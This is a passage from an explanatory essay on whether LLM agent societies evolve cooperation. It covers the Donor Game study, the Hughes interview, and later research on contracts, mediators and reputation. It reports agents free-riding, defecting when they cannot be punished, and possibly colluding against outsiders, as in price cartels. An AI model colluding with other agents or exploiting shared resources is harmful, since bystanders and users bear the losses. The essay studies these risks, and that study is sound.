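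One strategy is weak evidence about the rest, but Hughes's comments in the interview support the same conclusion. When the history covered only one round, Claude improved less and Gemini's small gains vanished, so the extra information helped. He and Vallinder then checked whether it helped because the agents understood justified punishment or because they knew more about their society. In preliminary tests, for which he gave no figures, Claude punished agents about equally whether they had refused a defector or had simply defected. He found the result sad but exciting, and wanted to see whether newer models that reason at length would do better.

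Hughes added that people feel the difference almost instinctively, which is only partly right. Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani (2020), in *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity*, asked 600 people in Japan to rate someone who helped or refused another person, on a scale from 3 to 15. In one story, a restaurant worker declines to cover a colleague's night shift. The median rating was 6 when the colleague was hard-working and 9 when the colleague was a known shirker. Since 9 is the middle of the scale, people excused the second refusal but did not admire it. In a bare giving game much like this one, the medians differed by only one point, 8 against 9. An agent that misses the distinction in an abstract game is therefore more like a person than Hughes implied.

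Language models may also be able to draw the distinction without acting on it. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, gave 21 models short scenarios and asked whether the donor deserved a good or bad reputation. Nearly all rated refusing to help a good person as bad, but their ratings of refusing to help a bad person varied. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model from the same family as the one in the Donor Game, mostly based its ratings on the act alone. In most model families, newer and larger models were more likely to excuse refusals to help a bad person. In a simulated population, excusing these refusals raised average cooperation from 0.51 to 0.75, where 1 is the maximum. The models were judging other people's behaviour, though, and an agent may act differently when its own resources are at stake.

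Claude's agents shared a practice, passed it on to newcomers, and gave less to those who gave less, which is enough for a social norm in the ordinary sense. It falls short of the kind of norm that theorists think is needed to keep cooperation stable, because an agent that gave less to a free-rider would look like a free-rider itself. Claude's successful societies could have this weakness without showing it, since ten generations may be too few for unconditional givers to spread and for defectors to spread after them.

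### Mixed company

Every society in the paper used a single model, and Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that real agents will be a mixture. Vallinder told The Cognitive Revolution that he had tried a mixed society, which began with four agents of each model and added two of each in every later generation. It scored only slightly higher than GPT-4o did alone, and its score declined a little over time. He thought the more selfish GPT-4o agents had at first benefited from the generosity of the others, who then noticed and gave less.

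There may be a simpler reason. Claude's first generation gave about half, and the GPT-4o strategies in the paper suggest that its agents started by giving closer to a fifth. A society with a third of its members from each model would then start below 44%, the level of Claude's worst run. If the threshold is real, such a society would fail even if no agent exploited another. Vallinder did not give a score or a number of runs, so this result is even more tentative than the others.

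Vallinder and Hughes also acknowledge that they used only one game, which may have appeared more often in one model's training data than in another's, and that they did not search thoroughly for better prompts. They say the experiments at least refute the claim that language models can universally evolve human-like cooperation. Strictly, the experiments show that two models did not do so with one set of instructions. The worry remains with newer models. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), large groups of agents built on three later models drifted towards selfishness in three other games.

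Labenz asked what would happen if one or two GPT-4o agents joined a Claude society that was already doing well. Vallinder had not tried this, but he expected the GPT-4o agents to lower the average slightly and not to thrive, because the Claude agents would stop giving to agents that gave nothing back.

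## Does the evidence justify treating cooperation as a safety problem?

GPT-4o's agents may have been stingy because they were following instructions. Vallinder and Hughes told every agent in the Donor Game that its goal was to "maximize the number of units you have after the final round". If hoarding was simply the way to follow that instruction, the experiment showed that the model obeyed a badly chosen prompt.

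### Would a better prompt be enough?

Claude's agents had the same instructions as GPT-4o's, and Claude's successful societies ended up with far more units. So as a group, GPT-4o's agents did poorly at their goal. But no single agent could have changed that by giving more, and each may have been following its instructions as well as it could.

Vallinder told The Cognitive Revolution that he had tried other prompts, though not systematically. Models cooperated when he told them to. When he only reminded them that others would repay their generosity later, he found it surprisingly hard to get GPT-4o to cooperate much more. Giving every agent the same personality, with traits chosen to favour cooperation, worked much better. But he never saw GPT-4o's societies improve from one generation to the next.

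Hughes replied that users will ask their agents to make money, win a game or buy groceries, and won't mention anyone else's interests. He doubted that a general instruction to cooperate could make up for this.

A general prompt may do more than Hughes expected. GovSim is a simulation in which agents share a resource they can exhaust. Curvo and Dragomir (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, reran it with and without a "universalization" prompt, which asks what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Large models sustained the resource either way, while smaller ones failed without the prompt. An assistant that asked itself this question would see what is wrong with booking every restaurant in the neighbourhood. But if it then booked only one table, it would lose out to assistants that hadn't asked, so the prompt gives users no reason to want it.

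If the obedience explanation is right, models should also cooperate when nobody gives them a selfish goal. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Corrupted by Reasoning*. Seven agents played 15 rounds of a public goods game with no goal set in their prompts. In each round, each agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pool, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally. With all seven in one pool, an agent got back only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, of each token it contributed. Agents could also join a group whose members could reward and punish one another.

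GPT-4o contributed 13.7 tokens on average. Neither it nor the other three conventional models ever free-rode, defined as giving 5 tokens or fewer. But o1-mini free-rode 69% of the time and o1-preview 51%. Both are early "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. So obedience may explain part of GPT-4o's behaviour in the Donor Game, but it cannot explain why the o1 models free-rode so often.

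### From a game to a society

Labenz asked how much we can learn about whole societies from small laboratory games. Hughes called this the problem of external validity and answered with Ostrom's example. After studying villages such as Törbel, she took her questions into the laboratory, because nobody can go back to 1673 and test what would have happened if the villagers had stopped enforcing their quotas. In an experiment with students, a researcher can change one rule for one group and compare that group with another.

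Hughes said that punishment and communication stood out in these experiments as helping groups to cooperate. He also said Ostrom's ideas now influence climate policy, where researchers ask whether companies, individuals and governments could organise themselves around carbon quotas without the United Nations prescribing everything.

The analogy shows that laboratory games can be useful, but not that the Donor Game is. Ostrom used the laboratory to find out why existing communities had solved their problem, whereas Vallinder and Hughes began in the laboratory, and no long-running society of AI agents exists to compare with theirs. GPT-4o also behaved differently across games, which is a reason not to read too much into one. It became stingier in the Donor Game but contributed freely to the common pool. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, 50 GPT-4o agents kept cooperating through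 100 generations of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, although how stable their cooperation was depended on who played whom and in which language.

Hughes's solution is to include people in the experiments. In their conference summary, Vallinder and Hughes say the most important next step is to study mixed societies of humans and LLM agents. Hughes told The Cognitive Revolution that even a noisy signal of where society might be in five years would let policymakers argue from evidence instead of soundbites.

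At least one small case with the same structure as the restaurant example has already occurred outside the laboratory. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis and colleagues point to AI crawlers competing to download training data from small code-hosting websites. Together the crawlers sent so much traffic that some sites went down, though nobody was trying to attack them.

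### Cooperation against outsiders

"Open Problems in Cooperative AI", the 2020 agenda that Hughes co-wrote, argues that cooperation can harm whoever is left out, as when students share answers in an exam or firms fix prices. It also warns that the skills agents use to cooperate can be used to coerce. An agent that understands what others want can strike a better bargain or find their weak spots, and one that can make a believable promise can also make a believable threat.

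The agenda nevertheless hypothesized that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill do more good than harm. By definition, cooperation benefits those who take part, whereas gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, as when two chess players both train and end up evenly matched. It added that, from the first complex cells to modern states, larger cooperative groups seem to have outdone smaller parasitic ones.

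This argument assumes that the gains are widely shared. If AI agents become better at cooperating with one another than with people, people are left out, and they have no matching gain in skill to offset the agents' advantage.

Vallinder and Hughes end their 2024 paper with the open question of how to build agents that can evolve cooperation when it benefits society but refuse to collude against people's norms, laws or interests. The Donor Game cannot help answer it because the game has no outsiders to harm. Agents that would run a price cartel could still get an excellent score. A better benchmark would include bystanders who lose when the agents cooperate.

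Collusion among agents is a plausible danger. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, cites earlier work in which much simpler pricing programs learned to collude without being programmed to. This is a good reason not to make agents as cooperative as possible, but it also strengthens the case for testing them in groups, since nobody can detect collusion by examining one agent.

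### Who would buy an altruistic car?

Labenz thinks of himself as a good person, but he was not sure he would buy "a somewhat altruistic self-driving car" that might sacrifice him for the greater good, and he expected many other buyers to feel the same. He asked how society can reach a good outcome if people want an AI that defects on their behalf.

Vallinder replied that it depends on the situation. He said agents acting for different people can often reach a result that benefits both sides, and then their owners will want them to cooperate. That is true, but it does not cover the case of the car, whose owner loses. Hughes talked about his hopes for science and called getting AIs to take part in the right parts of society a "bump" on the way. Neither explained why anyone would buy the car. Vallinder came closer to an explanation a little later, when he said agents would need standards or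 regulations designed to create trust.

Willis and colleagues simulated what happens without such rules. They gave each of 512 simulated users an assistant built on one of three models and told to be either selfish or public-spirited. After each set of games, users compared earnings with a random peer and tended to copy the peer's model and attitude if the peer had earned more. In larger groups, selfish assistants took over and everyone ended up poorer. The players were anonymous and saw only how many others had cooperated, so nobody could build a good reputation.

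The car is an extreme case, because an owner who dies never benefits from other people's altruistic cars. In the coffee jar and restaurant table examples, a user can want a selfish assistant and still prefer a rule that restrains everyone's assistant, including their own.

### What contracts and mediators add

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several such rules. They tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and told each to maximise its own points. The models made more than 50,000 decisions in four social dilemmas. In one, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, but if the prices differ, the player who named the lower one gets $2 more and the other gets $2 less. Both do well if they name $5, but each has a reason to undercut the other until they reach $2.

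In one-shot games with no additional rules, the recent models nearly always defected. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Its cooperation was partly accidental, because it sometimes identified the best move but chose at random anyway to "stay unpredictable".

A contract can change which move is best. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Suppose both players sign a contract that makes anyone who defects pay the other 2. If the other player cooperates, cooperating still brings 2, but defecting brings 3 − 2 = 1. If the other player defects, cooperating brings 0 + 2 = 2, while defecting brings 1 because the two payments cancel out. A selfish player will therefore cooperate whatever the other does.

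A mediator is a program that plays for anyone who delegates the decision to it. It might cooperate when both players delegate and defect when only one does, so delegating is safe. The models themselves proposed contracts or mediators, voted on them, and played under the winner.

Tewolde and colleagues scored the results so that 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates. They also simulated users switching to whichever models earned the most:

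| Rule added | Equal mix of models | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with a longer history | 23% | not tested |
| Reputation, with the partner's own record only | 32% | not tested |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

These results give the answer that Labenz did not get. Users who pursue their own interests make a bad situation slightly worse when there are no rules, but they bring about almost complete cooperation when there are contracts, mediators or repeated play. However, the simulation had only two or three players at a time, and the software enforced every contract perfectly. It would be harder to get 64 anonymous assistants to sign a contract, and someone would have to collect the fines it imposed.

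Reputation, the mechanism in the Donor Game, performed worst. A longer history seemed to reduce cooperation, although it had helped Claude in 2024. The margins of error are wide enough that this difference may be due to chance. Another model analysed the reasoning behind the decisions and hardly ever found appeals to social norms or to inequity aversion, the trait Hughes's team had built into its agents in 2018.

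This favours designed institutions over evolved norms, but the comparison was uneven. The reputation games lasted five rounds on average, and no agent passed a strategy on to a successor, so norms had little chance to develop. The contrast is also not very sharp in practice, since Törbel's norm is a written rule backed by fines.

### Does reasoning make models selfish?

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues concluded that better reasoning can undermine cooperation. Li and Shirado (2025) found the same in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, where reasoning models cooperated less and enforced norms less across six games. Hughes had hoped that such models would understand justified punishment better.

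Other results complicate this. In the public goods study itself, the reasoning model o3-mini gave 9.3 tokens on average when set to think briefly and 12.6 when set to think at length, although it free-rode 30% of the time at the longer setting. *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* (van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues, 2025) repeated the GovSim experiments and found that models trained to reason did better than general-purpose models of similar size.

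No rerun of the Donor Game itself on newer models has turned up. The closest is the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, in which a donor either pays a fixed cost c to give the recipient a larger benefit b, or gives nothing. As in the Donor Game, the roles swap each round. If agents refuse anyone known to have refused others, giving costs c now and brings b one round later. It is worthwhile if

γ ≥ c/b,

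where γ is how much an agent values the next round compared with this one. If gifts double in value, an agent has to care about the next round at least half as much as the present.

This works only if other agents learn what a donor did. When only the two agents involved knew, GPT-4o Mini gave 36% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave 8% of the time, and two other models never gave. Zhu and colleagues then let recipients broadcast comments about donors, in tones ranging from praise to harsh criticism. Cooperation rose, and the agents gradually shut out persistent defectors. This agrees with the finding about communication that Hughes took from Ostrom.

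Reasoning models in this experiment tended to give when a good reputation would benefit them and to hold back when it would not, while ordinary chat models sometimes gave when they had nothing to gain. That could explain why reasoning seems to harm cooperation in some games and help it in others. It also fits *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), in which Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with extortionate ones. If models increasingly follow incentives, their cooperation will depend more on the rules they operate under and less on their dispositions.

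Models still differ greatly in how much they cooperate. Affonso tested 25 of them on 38 games and found similar scores for coordination and strategic depth. But in dilemmas where the same players met repeatedly, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size or reasoning ability did. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also found that the developer was the best predictor of whether a population ended up cooperative or aggressive.

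This evidence strongly supports Hughes's claim that standard benchmarks miss some problems. Even a high cooperation rate can mislead. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its games through round nine but in none in round ten, when nobody could retaliate. The Claude Opus models still cooperated about 57% of the time in that last round.

### What Hughes would do about it

Hughes told The Cognitive Revolution that he prefers an empirical answer to doctrine, and he wants more people to build evaluations that follow a society of agents over time. Affonso's results suggest that developers would have to repeat these evaluations for every release. A company that upgraded from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would have seen cooperation fall from 50% to 6%, while Google's models became more cooperative. Willis and colleagues offer one practical way to test before release, which is to have a model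 describe its strategy in words and then turn it into code. A developer can read the code, run it against hundreds of other strategies, and reject it if necessary.

Hughes also wants developers to learn from what happens after release. He compared the task to a "wicked problem" in software, where programmers discover the right approach only halfway through. He cited Apple as an example of good practice because it withdrew its AI news summaries after seeing that they did not work. This approach suits mistakes that a company can undo. He also asked for safe, controlled experiments to find out which changes may be hard to reverse.

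Labenz then raised open-weight release, in which a developer publishes a model for anyone to download. Hughes declined to take a side, saying that he hadn't thought about it enough and that the answer probably depended on context. He admitted that he was dodging the question. His modesty is reasonable, but it leaves a gap in his proposals. If a downloaded model turns out to behave badly in large groups, its developer cannot withdraw it as Apple withdrew its summaries.

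### Who else is concerned?

A month after the interview, Hughes co-authored *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report with more than 40 authors, led by Lewis Hammond of the Cooperative AI Foundation. It divides failures among AI agents into three kinds. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may conflict needlessly, and agents may collude when people don't want them to. The restaurant assistants are an example of the second kind. The co-authors include Joel Leibo, who had worked with Hughes on the 2018 experiment, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. Because the report has so many authors, it is better evidence that the concern is widespread than of what Hughes thinks about any detail.

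In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced up to $10m for outside researchers, in partnership with Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and with support from Google.org. The announcement repeats Hughes's complaint that most safety evaluations look at models in isolation. Hughes used to work at Google DeepMind and advises the Cooperative AI Foundation, so this support is not entirely independent. The sum is also modest, a fifth of what Inherent had raised by that May.

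The call is for realistic test environments; studies of how groups of agents behave and fail; secure systems for identity, reputation and commitment; and ways to monitor agents after release. The test environments and monitoring are close to what Hughes asked for. But the announcement never mentions norms, and it describes reputation and commitment as infrastructure for researchers to stress-test.
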